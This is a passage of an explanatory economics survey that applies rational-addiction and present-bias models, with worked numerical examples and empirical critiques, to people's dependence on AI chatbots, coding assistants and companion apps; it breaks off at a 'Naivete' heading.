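# AI dependence as habit-forming consumption: economic models, evidence and welfare

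## What it means to depend on AI, in economic terms

Economists call a good habit-forming when past use raises present demand for it. The usual example is cigarettes, which economists have studied for decades, along with alcohol and illegal drugs, to learn how habits respond to prices and when a government has grounds to step in. The same ideas apply to the AI chatbots and coding assistants that people use for work and study, and to companion apps, which offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner.

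In February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily and 4% used them almost constantly, while 51% did not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. These figures measure use. How many of these people depend on AI is a separate question, and the answer varies with the definition of dependence.

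### Habits as a stock

Someone who has smoked a pack a day for ten years gets more from the next cigarette than someone who has never smoked gets from a first one. Much of what the smoker gets is relief, and a day without cigarettes would be hard. The two people face the same product at the same price and differ only in their history. Economists summarize that history as the consumption stock, a running total of past use that fades over time and affects how much present use is worth. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treated it as a kind of capital that builds up through "learning by doing" and wears away at a steady rate.

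Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer delegates twenty small coding tasks a week to an AI assistant, and that a tenth of her stock of past delegation fades each week. The stock levels off near 200, where the weekly loss equals the twenty tasks added. If she stops delegating, half of it is gone in about seven weeks. Her history changes the value of the next delegated task in two ways. She has learned how to brief the assistant and where to look for its mistakes, so delegation goes better. She has also written less code herself, so working by hand goes worse. Both changes widen the gap between working with AI and working without it, which increases her demand for the assistant.

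A habit's pull can grow stronger without leading to more use. Becker and Murphy point out that a person who looks ahead also considers the future harm of continuing a harmful habit, and that this harm can grow as the stock of past use rises. A smoker may want a cigarette more than she did last year and still smoke less. Economists use the term adjacent complementarity for cases where the stronger pull outweighs the added harm, so that greater past use leads a person to choose greater present use. Becker and Murphy built their rational addiction model on this idea and worked out the conditions for it.

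### Reliance, overreliance, dependence and addiction

Researchers in different fields use these four words differently, and ordinary speech runs them together. The programmer's case helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | The programmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on what the AI produces | She adds a function that the assistant wrote to her program |
| Overreliance | Acting on it when it is wrong | The function has a bug, and she accepts it anyway |
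| Dependence | Past use has made it costly to do without the AI | When the service is down, her work takes much longer than it would have before she adopted it |
| Addiction | Dependence together with impaired control, so that use continues against the person's own considered wishes | She has resolved several times to write her own code on Fridays, and each time she has failed |

The term "overreliance" comes from research on people who make decisions with the help of automated advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and a usually unintentional one that comes from trusting the system more than it deserves. The concept requires a right answer to check the AI's output against, and a conversation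 about loneliness has none. For companion apps, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that turning to an AI for comfort becomes overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. This meaning is much closer to addiction than the one used in research on decisions.

People depend on AI to the extent that they would find it hard to go without, and how much they use it is a poor guide to that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, does not count exchanges of a hundred messages or more on complex tasks as dependency if nothing else points to it. It also does not count a preference for AI over other resources, provided those resources remain available and still work.

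*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach, asking 119 software practitioners to imagine arriving at work and finding their AI tools gone. Forty-five of them described slower or more laborious work. Thirty-five expected little or no effect, including one who would go back to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These answers are guesses, but they describe work getting harder rather than stopping.

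The same survey shows why addiction needs separate evidence. On most questions about addiction-like behavior, such as restlessness when the tool was unavailable, more than half of respondents chose "often" or "very often", but their written answers rarely described a loss of control. de Souza Santos and colleagues give more weight to the written answers and conclude that addiction-related behavior is marginal among programmers. That reading is reasonable, though the tick-box answers do not fit it well.

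*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which concerns whether a person is right to accept or reject an output, from problematic use, which concerns whether the person can control their engagement with the system at all.

Economists often use "addiction" to mean any habit. Grossman and Chaloupka (1998), in *A Survey of Economic Models of Addictive Behavior*, treat the two words as synonyms and say a person can be addicted to jogging, classical music or detective novels. By that definition, a programmer is addicted to AI if delegating more work to it this month leads her to delegate more next month, even if she is happy with the arrangement. A clinician would want to know whether she had tried to cut down and failed. For AI, the clinical sense is more useful because it separates people who have built their work around a tool from people who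 cannot stop using it.

### Dependence without harm

A short-sighted person would struggle without glasses because they help so much, and nobody concludes that glasses have made the wearer worse off. Electricity is a closer parallel to AI, because past use has made losing it more harmful. Households threw out their oil lamps and coal stoves, and a power cut now disrupts far more than it would have in 1900. They are still better off with electricity as long as it seldom fails and they can afford it. If either of those changed, getting rid of the lamps and stoves would start to look like a real loss.

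We cannot tell whether depending on a tool was a mistake just from how much disruption its loss causes. We also need to know what the person gained while they had it, how likely they were to lose it, and whether they would have made the same choice had they foreseen the consequences.

Research on companion apps gives some evidence that even emotional reliance can occur without harm. Nguyen and colleagues read 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were only role-play. They found at least one behavior associated with overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible signs of harm in 10.5%. The harm figure is probably too low, because a transcript shows effects on a user's friendships or sleep only if the user mentions them. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues hold that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being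 or autonomy.

### Three stocks that AI use can build

A single stock is adequate for modeling cigarette use, but AI use can build at least three, which affect the user differently.

Fluency is knowing which tasks to hand over to the tool, how to describe them and what to check afterward. It makes later use more productive, so it fits with what Becker and Murphy call beneficial goods, those whose past consumption raises future well-being or earnings. But some of this skill is specific to one product. A programmer who has spent a year learning the quirks of one assistant loses part of that investment if her employer switches to another, and the prospect of that loss may keep her with the first assistant even when a rival is better.

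Skill erosion is the gradual loss of a person's unaided skill, their ability to do a task alone, when AI does the task for them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models this with a simple rule from earlier work by Caosun and Aral, in which skill drifts toward a level set by the share of the work a person still does without AI. Under this rule, someone who delegates 60% of a task eventually has 40% of their potential skill. The rule is assumed, not measured, but it reflects the idea that practice maintains ability.

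The loss of skill matters mainly when the AI fails, changes or becomes too expensive, or when someone has to judge whether its output is any good. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI has some probability of failing in each period, at which point workers must do the job with whatever skill they have kept. The model rightly separates how much the AI can do from how often it fails, since a very capable system leaves its users more exposed if it fails often than if it almost never does. Some users notice the loss before anything fails. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence on AI with fading abilities and reduced confidence.

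Emotional attachment raises the value of the next conversation and the pain of losing access. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described it as the loss of a relationship and, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Attachment is harder to classify as a benefit or a harm than either kind of skill. It can comfort a person who has few other sources of comfort, but it can also take the place of other people.

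Using AI for work mostly builds fluency, though workers also lose some skill in whatever they stop practicing. An experienced worker loses some of an ability she already had, while a student may never acquire it. The student's loss is also more serious, because the purpose of a school essay is what the student learns by writing it. Using AI for companionship mainly builds attachment. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) also treat loss of skill and addiction as distinct risks, linking loss of skill to the habit of handing mental work to a machine, and addiction to attachment and dependence.

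The match between uses and stocks is loose, however. Suh and colleagues followed up 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI. People with strong practical motives, such as finding information or learning, also reported more problematic use later. Emotional use, which means turning to AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties, accounted for almost all of that link. People who take up AI for work can evidently come to use it for comfort. The finding needs some caution because the questionnaire for problematic use itself asks about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which creates part of the overlap with emotional use. The follow-up survey also asked about what people used AI for and about problematic use at the same time, so it is hard to tell which came first.

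### Costs, mistakes and welfare

Most of the harms of a habit come later than its pleasures, so people's choices about habits depend a good deal on how they weigh the future. Discounting means giving later harms and benefits less weight than present ones. At a rate of 5% a year, a loss of $100 next year counts for about $95 today. Economists do not regard this as an error, because a person who discounts at a constant rate can make a plan and keep to it.

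Present bias is the tendency to give the present extra weight over all later times, beyond ordinary discounting, and it can lead people to abandon their plans. On Sunday, a student decides to write Tuesday's essay himself, because the learning seems worth the effort when the effort is two days away. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, so he has a chatbot write the essay. If he fully expected on Sunday to keep to the plan, he also shows naivete, the failure to foresee one's own self-control problems. A student who knew himself better might use a commitment device, which is a way to restrict one's own later choices. For example, he might have a friend change the password to his chatbot account and keep it from him until Wednesday.

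Projection bias is a different mistake, in which people choose as if their future tastes will resemble their present ones and so overlook that use forms a habit. It requires no weakness of will. Someone trying a companion app for the first time feels little need for it and assumes she will feel the same in six months.

Mistakes of this kind produce internalities, which are costs that people impose on their future selves and fail to take into account when choosing. A programmer who knows that her unaided skill will decline, and accepts this to work faster, bears a cost but no internality, because she took it into account when choosing. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on other people and is not reflected in the price. If the programmer's weakened judgment lets a security flaw through, her employer's customers are harmed, and the subscription fee does not reflect that harm. Sharing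 what she has learned with a colleague creates a beneficial externality.

Economists measure the benefit to users as consumer surplus, the value a person gets from a good beyond what they pay for it. A user who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it free has a surplus of $30 a month. This figure is harder to interpret for habit-forming goods, because a user may be willing to pay $30 partly because earlier use has left her less able to manage alone. Economists use "welfare" to mean how well off people are over their whole lives, counting the surplus they enjoy and subtracting the costs they overlooked or passed on to others.

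The first question about AI is therefore when dependence lowers welfare. If people foresee the habit and weigh its costs correctly, regulation should depend only on the harm that users do to others. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* identifies this as a key prediction of Becker and Murphy's model. If people misjudge their future selves, regulation should also account for internalities, the harm to themselves that they fail to consider. Grossman and Chaloupka add the condition that the policy must not cost more than the harm it removes.

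The second question is which policies for other habit-forming goods would also work for AI. Governments have taxed cigarettes and alcohol, set minimum ages for buying them and restricted their use in schools and workplaces. A tax works by raising the price, but many people use chatbots for free. A rule that restricts all AI use would also restrict useful use. Little is lost when an office worker smokes less, but a programmer who delegates less to AI may also produce less.

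## The rational addiction model applied to AI use

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, tested how much addictive behavior they could explain without assuming that addicts make mistakes. In an interview reposted as *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), Murphy describes the method as working out what "a perfectly rational individual" would do on realizing that smoking today raises his demand for smoking later. Applied to a coding assistant or a companion app, the same reasoning gives the amount of AI a person would use if she foresaw the habit and weighed its drawbacks correctly.

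### The parts of the model

In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's satisfaction at any moment, which economists call utility, depends on three things:

U = u(y, a, S)

Here a is present use of the habit-forming good, S is the consumption stock left by past use, and y is everything else the person consumes. For AI, a could be hours of use a week. The stock raises the value of the next hour of use and also affects the person directly. For example, a programmer whose unaided skill has faded is worse off whenever she has to work without AI.

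The stock changes over time according to a second equation:

dS/dt = a − δS − h(D)

Here δ is the fraction of the stock that fades in each period, and D is what the person spends to reduce the stock faster. A smoker might pay for a clinic, and a programmer might set aside an afternoon a week to write code by hand. Becker and Murphy show that people spend more on reducing the stock as it grows.

In their terms, a good is harmful if the stock built up by consuming it lowers later utility and earnings, and beneficial if the stock raises them. AI use builds both kinds of stock, so only evidence can settle which has the larger effect on a given user. The evidence on companion apps is hard to fit into either class. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey by Marriott and Pitardi of almost 600 US users of AI friendship apps. App features such as constant availability and agreeableness had significant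 effects on addiction but insignificant effects on well-being. A harmful stock should lower well-being at some point, but a survey of current users is a weak test for harm that builds slowly.

A person who looks ahead responds to the full price of the good, which is its money price plus the money value of the future harm from using it. For a beneficial good, she subtracts the value of the future benefit instead. The full price of a free chatbot may therefore be well above or below zero.

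Adjacent complementarity holds when the stock's pull on present use outweighs the added future harm. Becker and Murphy's condition for this is

(σ + 2δ) × P > H

P, the pull, is how much one more unit of stock adds to the value of one more hour of use. H is how fast the harm from each further unit of stock rises as the stock grows. A higher discount rate σ or fading rate δ increases the left-hand side, because harm counts for less when the future is discounted more heavily or the harm wears off faster.

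People who give the future little weight are therefore more likely to form harmful habits. Other things being equal, the same is true of people with fewer years ahead of them, and Becker and Murphy describe the old as "rationally 'myopic'" for this reason. A programmer two years from retirement loses little by letting her unaided skill decline, while a student who does the same may miss it for forty years.

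### A worked example

Invented numbers show how these parts fit together. Suppose that a person's satisfaction from AI, in dollars a week, is

10a − a²/2 + 0.3aS − 0.1S²

where a is hours of use a week. Each period lasts a year. Half the stock fades over the year while the year's use adds to it, and the person values next year at 0.9 of this one. AI is free at first.

For someone with no history of use, the first hour is worth about $10 and each further hour is worth a dollar less than the one before. Each unit of stock adds 30 cents to the value of an hour. The last term is the harm from the habit, which quadruples when the stock doubles. If use stays at *a* hours, the stock settles at 2*a*, because the half that fades each year then equals that year's new use.

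Someone who ignores the future keeps adding hours until one more is worth nothing to her today. One more hour is worth 10 − a + 0.3S. Once the stock has settled at S = 2a, this equals 10 − 0.4a, which is zero at 25 hours.

Someone who plans ahead also counts an hour's later effects. The hour adds one unit to next year's stock, which changes next year's satisfaction by 0.3a − 0.2S, or −0.1a when S is 2a. Half the unit is left the year after and a quarter the year after that, and she discounts each year by a factor of 0.9. The total harm is 0.1a × 0.9/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.164a. She stops where the value of another hour to her now equals this future cost, so 10 − 0.4a = 0.164a, which gives about 17.7 hours. The full price of an hour is then $2.90, all of it future cost.

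If the provider starts charging $1 an hour permanently, the equation becomes 9 − 0.4a = 0.164a, and use eventually falls by 1.77 hours to about 16.0. The fall takes time because her stock from earlier, heavier use is 35.5, above its new long-run level of 31.9. Under her best plan, each unit of excess stock raises her use by about 0.171 hours, so the excess of 3.55 units keeps first-year use 0.61 hours above its new long-run level. Her use therefore falls by 1.17 hours immediately, and about a third of the remaining excess disappears in each year that follows.

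| | Plans ahead | Ignores the future |
|---|---|---|
| Steady use, hours a week | 17.7 | 25 |
| Satisfaction at steady use, dollars a week | 83.0 | 62.5 |
| Fall in use at once, permanent $1 price rise | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Fall in use in the long run, permanent $1 price rise | 1.77 | 2.50 |
| Fall in use this year, $1 price rise for this year only | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Fall in use this year, permanent $1 rise announced for next year | 0.33 | 0 |

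The person who ignores the future uses AI about 40% more than the planner and gets a quarter less out of it. Her use also responds more to price in the long run, because each unit of habit stock adds 0.3 hours to her use, compared with 0.171 for the planner.

The last row matters most for testing the theory. The planner cuts back before the price changes because she expects to use less AI next year, which will make a large stock less valuable to her. Becker and Murphy regard this response to expected prices as a major way to distinguish rational habits from short-sighted ones. The planner also responds less to a one-year price rise than to a permanent one, while the person who ignores the future responds equally to both in the first year.

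The pull is set at 0.3 here, but nobody has measured it for AI, and a modest error in it would greatly change the results. An extra unit of stock today also raises the future harm from an hour of use, by about 0.116. If the pull were smaller than this increase, heavier past use would lead to lighter present use, and there would be no habit in the economic sense. If the pull were 0.4, steady use would be 50 hours a week.

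### Thresholds, quitting and relapse

When the pull reaches about 0.455, the example no longer has a stable level of use. Becker and Murphy treat such cases as central to their theory. They describe an unstable steady state, a level of use that persists only if a person is exactly at it. Someone slightly below it drifts toward zero, while someone slightly above it uses more and more, perhaps until she reaches a higher level that is stable.

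Becker and Murphy expect strongly addictive goods to divide people into two groups, with many consuming little or nothing and many consuming a substantial amount. This would explain why few people smoke only a little. Chatbot use in the United States roughly fits this pattern, since half of adults do not use chatbots and a quarter use them daily. But the same pattern would appear if chatbots were useful in some jobs and useless in others, or if half the population had not yet tried them.

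Thresholds also mean that a temporary event can have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War and comes home with a stock large enough to keep him using, although they note that most veterans stopped. A companion app might have the same effect on someone who installs it after a divorce. If she uses it enough during the lonely months to pass the threshold, she keeps talking to it after she has found company again; otherwise, her use fades.

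The same logic explains quitting. When the link between present and future use is very strong, moderate use is never the best choice. A person whose stock is just above a critical level plans to use the good heavily in future, which makes heavy use worthwhile now. Just below that level, she plans to stop, which leaves her little reason to use it today. A small change in her circumstances can therefore take her from heavy use to none, which smokers call going cold turkey. In the model, stopping is painful, but she accepts the pain in exchange for a larger gain later. The model implies that people strongly attached to an AI companion will tend to delete the account at once, while people with weak habits will cut down gradually.

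Failed attempts to quit are harder to explain, since a perfect planner might be expected to succeed on the first try. Becker and Murphy answer that she may not know which method of quitting is least painful, so she tries several. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that different methods suit different people. They analyzed 334 Reddit entries by people describing addictive chatbot use, and sorted the cases into escapist roleplay, attachment to a simulated companion, and endless pursuit of information. The recovery strategies people found helpful differed among these types. Because the entries come from people who chose to write about the problem, they cannot show how common these patterns are.

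Becker and Murphy explain binges by adding a second stock. In their example of overeating, one stock changes quickly and raises appetite, while the other, body weight, changes slowly and lowers it. Eating rises until the added weight curbs it, then falls until the weight is lost, and the cycle repeats. For a companion app, attachment might be the fast stock, and a backlog of missed sleep and neglected work the slow one.

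### Why the model finds no case for a tax

If a person foresees the habit, plans without mistakes and harms nobody else, any dependence she develops is part of a plan she prefers to every other plan open to her. A tax or ban can only move her to a plan she likes less.

If the planner in the example is banned from using AI once her use has settled, her welfare falls from $83 a week to −$126 in the first year, because she still bears the harm from her accumulated stock but gets none of the benefit. It rises to −$31 in the second year and −$8 in the third, and approaches zero, the level of someone who never used AI. The size of the drop measures her dependence. The drop does not mean that starting was a mistake, because she was better off than a non-user in every year before the ban.

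A tax of $1 an hour does less damage, assuming the government returns the revenue to her as a lump sum. Her satisfaction falls to $78.90 a week in the first year, and she remains worse off than before the tax for eight years. After that she is slightly better off, eventually by about 20 cents a week. She knew she could get this gain by cutting down on her own, but given the weight she puts on later years, it did not make up for the earlier losses.

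The argument depends on accepting those weights. Becker and Murphy say they use a weak concept of rationality, which allows a person to discount the future as heavily as she likes. The user who spends 25 hours a week with AI and enjoys it less is also rational by this standard, if she gives later years no weight. They ask whether anyone should call such a person rational. If we say no, the case against the tax fails for her, even though her behavior fits the model.

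To the objection that real addicts are unhappy, Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because of events that made them unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the good. This is a good reason to be careful about judging companion apps by their users' loneliness, since some users were lonely before they started.

### Regret without a mistake

In the original model, no user wishes she had never started, because she knew from the beginning how the habit would develop. Orphanides and Zervos (1995), in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, drop the assumption that people know how addictive a good will be for them. In their model, the good is more harmful to some people than to others, and each person starts with a belief about her own risk and revises it as she uses the good. Every choice is the best one given what she believes at the time, but some people still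 become addicted and regret it.

Suppose a companion app is a harmless comfort to nine people in ten and leads the tenth into a habit that crowds out friends and sleep. Nobody knows in advance who the tenth person is, so trying the app can be a sensible bet for all ten. The person who is prone to addiction finds out only by using it, and by the time the evidence is clear, she has built up a stock of past use that makes stopping painful. According to Orphanides and Zervos, the people in most danger are those who are prone to addiction and believe that "it could not happen to them".

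This version suits AI better than the original. Smokers today can learn from several generations of other smokers, but someone who opens a companion app has only a few years of other people's experience to go on, much of it with older systems that behaved differently. This version also changes the policy conclusions. A warning that helps the tenth person recognize early that she is at risk has value even though nobody has made a mistake, while a tax high enough to stop her would also deter the nine who benefit.

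### Cigarettes and milk

Economists have mostly tested the theory on cigarettes. If smokers look ahead, their smoking today should depend on past prices, which shaped their stock, and on future prices, which shape their plans. The standard equation is

use now = θ × (use last period) + βθ × (use next period) − γ × (price now)

A positive θ means the good is habit-forming. The coefficient on next period's use should be zero if people ignore the future, and θ multiplied by the discount factor β if they plan as the theory assumes.

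Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, found that lower past and future prices did tend to raise present smoking. The long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response, compared with about one and a half times in the AI example above. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* used data on individual adults from a national health survey and also rejected the view that smokers act short-sightedly.

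The same method also finds addiction where there is none. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard equation to milk, eggs and oranges, and the results suggested that people were rationally addicted to all three. Milk consumption changes slowly, so this year's figure is close to last year's and next year's, and both predict it in a regression. Their simulations produced the same false result whenever consumption was persistent, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They conclude that researchers often cannot use data on total consumption over time to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

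Defenders of the theory reply that the equation does not need to include next period's use, because a planner's use settles onto a path where this period's use depends on last period's use and on prices, as in the worked example. When economists estimated this simpler form on simulated and real data, milk no longer looked addictive. This is a good correction, but it came long after the early cigarette results had established the theory's reputation.

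Smokers' response to health information provides another kind of evidence. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, the new information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34%. They say this "blatantly contradicts" the view that most smokers ignored the future. It does, and so does the finding in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that smokers respond to tax increases announced but not yet imposed. However, a smoker with present bias may also cut down when she hears of a coming tax, so these results rule out complete short-sightedness but not other kinds of poor planning.

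### Does anyone plan like this?

Rogeberg's main objection in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004) is that the rational addiction model requires people to plan perfectly, not just look ahead. To choose today's consumption, a person in the model must plan her use for the rest of her life, with exact estimates of how every cigarette will affect every later one and of all future prices and rules. Economists need advanced mathematics to solve this problem, and people did poorly at it in experiments Rogeberg cites. He argues that smokers' response to health warnings is weak evidence that they can solve it, because paying some attention to the future is very different from foreseeing all of it.

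Defenders of the model usually argue that a theory may rest on false assumptions as long as it predicts well, just as a skilled billiards player behaves as if she had solved the equations of motion without having done so. Rogeberg accepts this argument for prediction but not for welfare. If people only behave as if they were carrying out the best plan, we can't conclude that they are living the best life open to them unless the problem they face really is the one in the model. This seems right, and it matters a great deal for AI use. A company could use the model to forecast demand for its chatbot without believing the assumptions, but a regulator who declined to act because users had knowingly chosen their dependence would need them to be close to true.

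Rogeberg also complains that the theory is too flexible. Economists have derived rational habits that rise, fall, cycle and even behave chaotically by changing their assumptions about what people like, so almost any pattern of use can count as support. The binge model above is open to the same criticism. Adding a second stock will produce cycles in chatbot use, but the explanation does little more than redescribe those cycles unless someone measures the stock separately.

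The philosopher Jon Elster argues that Becker's theories are incoherent as well as unrealistic. The charge of incoherence has less support, and Rogeberg has disputed it. Elster's stronger argument is that addicts are ambivalent and often want help in controlling themselves. Becker and Murphy reply that a smoker who "wants to but cannot" quit resembles a single person who wants to but cannot marry: both will act once the long-term benefit sufficiently exceeds the short-term loss. This comparison fits someone looking for a less painful way to stop, but it works less well for someone who asks a friend to change her password to lock herself out. A person whose plans are consistent over time has no reason to restrict her future choices, because she will later want to do exactly what she wants now.

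For the same reason, the model has no variable for impaired control. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic use of generative AI, says researchers must show impaired control, negative consequences, distress and trouble functioning before calling a behavior addictive. It adds that psychiatry does not recognize dependence on something merely for its usefulness as an addiction, and that emotional reliance on AI may carry more risk. By these standards, Becker and Murphy's theory describes dependence rather than addiction. It is more plausible for a programmer who has reorganized her work around an assistant than for the cases that worry clinicians.

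Even the programmer may not meet the model's requirements. Reviewing earlier research on technology use, de Souza Santos and colleagues describe dependent users as generally aware of their dependence but likely to underestimate how much they use the tool. She would also have to predict the price and quality of AI years ahead, and people in the industry have been badly wrong about both.

Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed academics who had contributed to the literature on the theory. Most called it a success story that demonstrates the power of economic reasoning, but most also thought the empirical evidence was weak. They disagreed about what evidence would validate the theory and what it implied for policy. One of the two surveyors is the theory's best-known critic within economics, but the respondents had worked on the theory themselves and so had reason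 to judge it favourably.

Parts of the theory are still useful despite this criticism. Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005), in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, allow that a theory with bizarre assumptions can help economists organize facts and reason with them, provided that nobody draws conclusions beyond those facts. For habit-forming goods, the useful parts include the stock of past consumption, the difference between short-run and long-run responses to price, and the effect of expected prices on present use. Economists can use these without assuming that people plan perfectly, but they need that assumption to claim that dependence leaves people better off.

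### Estimating the model for AI

No one appears to have estimated a rational addiction demand equation for AI use. Research on AI addiction has so far relied on questionnaires, interviews and users' posts, which can describe a habit but not how it responds to prices. The closest digital precedent seems to be Kwon's *Excessive dependence on mobile social apps* (2016), which studies phone apps from a rational addiction perspective.

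Estimating the model for AI use would require records of the same people's use over many periods, because totals across all users could falsely suggest addiction, as they did for milk. It would also require price changes unrelated to demand. These are scarce because many people pay nothing and many others have an employer who pays. Changes in usage allowances could be used instead. If a provider halved the free allowance for a randomly chosen group of users, it would in effect raise the price for that group alone.

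Changing quality is a more serious difficulty. A cigarette in 1990 was much like one in 1980, while an AI model is often out of date within months. Rising use may therefore reflect a growing habit or a better product, and the standard equation does not separate the two effects. It would help to compare users who have the same model at the same time but whose past use differs for reasons outside their control.

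The sharpest test would be for a provider to tell some users, chosen at random, that their allowance will shrink in three months, and then track their use until it does. Users who have a habit and plan ahead should start to cut back at once, while those who ignore the future should carry on as before. Work tasks complicate the test, because a programmer who expects a smaller allowance in March may hurry to finish her delegated work in February, which would raise her use just when the theory predicts a fall. The test would be cleaner for conversation with a companion, which is harder to do in advance. Researchers could also run the same analysis on a service that plainly forms no habit, such as a currency converter. If that appeared addictive as well, the result would be a false positive, like the earlier finding for milk.

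## Models of addiction in which people make mistakes

Most economists who dropped the assumption of perfect planning kept Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption and changed how the person chooses. In their models, she may give the present too much weight, misjudge her future tastes, use the good in response to a cue, or find it tiring to resist. Some of these weaknesses do little harm, but others can leave her worse off than if she had never started.

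### Three users

Suppose that *a* hours of AI use per week are worth 10a − a²/2 dollars to a person now, and that each hour costs her $6 later in lost skill. This example leaves out habit, so her only decision is how many hours to use AI.

After *a* hours of AI use, another hour is worth 10 − *a* dollars to the user now, but it costs her $6 later in lost skill. A careful user counts the full $6 and stops at 4 hours. A present-biased user who gives later costs half their weight counts only $3 and stops at 7 hours. A user who does not know that she is losing skill counts none of the later cost and stops at 10 hours, when another hour is worth nothing to her.

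| User | Later cost she counts, per hour | Hours a week | Value now | Cost later | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $6 | 4 | $32.00 | $24 | $8.00 |
| Present-biased | $3 | 7 | $45.50 | $42 | $3.50 |
| Unaware | $0 | 10 | $50.00 | $60 | −$10.00 |

The present-biased user would be better off using AI less, but she is still better off with it than without it. The unaware user would be better off if she had never had AI. The loss grows with the square of the share of the cost that a person overlooks. Someone who overlooks a tenth of the cost loses 18 cents a week, someone who overlooks half loses $4.50, and someone who overlooks all of it loses $18.

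However, the gap between present bias and ignorance depends on the numbers. If an hour of use cost more than about $6.67 in lost skill, the user who counts half the cost would also lose overall, while a careful user would still gain.

Different mistakes can lead to the same choice. Someone who gives later losses their full weight, but believes her skill will fade half as fast as it really does, also picks 7 hours. Better information would help her but not the present-biased user, who already knows how large the losses will be.

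### Present bias

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, put present bias into Becker and Murphy's model. Their smoker judges her choices by

u(now) + β × [δ × u(next period) + δ² × u(the period after) + ...]

where u is her satisfaction in each period, δ is ordinary discounting, and β is an extra discount on everything that lies in the future. If β is 1, she is Becker and Murphy's planner. If β is 0.5 and δ is close to 1, she counts a dollar of harm next week as about 50 cents, but she sees almost no difference between harm in ten weeks and harm in eleven. She therefore makes patient plans and impatient choices.

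Smokers' plans to quit tend to fail. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. Among adults, more than half of serious attempts to quit failed within a week. A smoker who plans well might need several attempts to quit before she learned how difficult it is, but it is hard to believe she would learn so slowly.

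Smokers also try to restrain themselves. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish self-control devices like this, which make smoking less attractive, from quitting aids, which make it easier to go without. Someone who plans perfectly might buy a quitting aid but would have no use for a self-control device. For a programmer, a refresher course in writing code by hand is a quitting aid, and software that locks her out of her AI assistant every Friday is a self-control device. If programmers pay for such software, the rational addiction model does not describe them.

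### Why foresight does not settle the matter

Gruber and Köszegi also improved on the earlier evidence that smokers look ahead. When they allowed for a separate trend in each state, the apparent effect of next year's tax on this year's smoking changed sign. Smokers could seldom have known about next year's tax anyway, because states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year in advance.

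They looked instead at the months between a tax increase being passed and taking effect, using birth records from 1989 to 1996 that show how much each mother smoked. Mothers cut down once their state had passed a tax increase, before the price went up. The estimates imply that an announced price rise of 10% reduced their smoking by roughly 2% before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose, however, because people stocked up. In California, sales jumped from 6.7 packs a person in November 1988 to 8.7 in December, just before a 25-cent tax increase. New mothers are not typical smokers, but their behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers ignore the future.

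The mothers' behavior fits present bias just as well, as the habit example from the previous section shows. In that example, AI was free, and the provider announced a permanent price of $1 an hour starting the next year. The table compares four users who differ only in how they weigh the future.

| User | Weight on next year | Weight on each later year, relative to the year before | Cut in use this year, hours a week |
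|---|---|---|---|
| Patient planner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Impatient planner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Present-biased user | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Ignores the future | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The impatient planner and the present-biased user cut back by the same amount, to two decimal places, whether or not the present-biased user foresees her own bias. But the impatient planner is following the plan she likes best and will continue to like best. The present-biased user would vote today for a small tax on AI starting next year, if she got the revenue back, because the tax would hold her to a plan she already prefers.

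Smokers' responses to future prices cannot show whether a cigarette tax should cover internalities as well as harm to other people. Gruber and Köszegi value the life a smoker loses per pack at about $30, roughly 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to others. Even a mild bias, with β at 0.9 from month to month, then justifies at least an extra dollar of tax per pack. This argument suits cigarettes unusually well because the harm is large and falls mostly on the smoker, whereas an hour of AI use may do no harm at all.

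In principle, economists could tell the models apart by comparing how people respond to price changes that are nearer or further in the future. Gruber and Köszegi had too little data to do this. A chatbot provider with millions of users could do it by telling randomly chosen groups one, two or six months ahead that their allowance will shrink. A single announcement, like the one suggested in the previous section, would show only whether users look ahead.

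### Naivete

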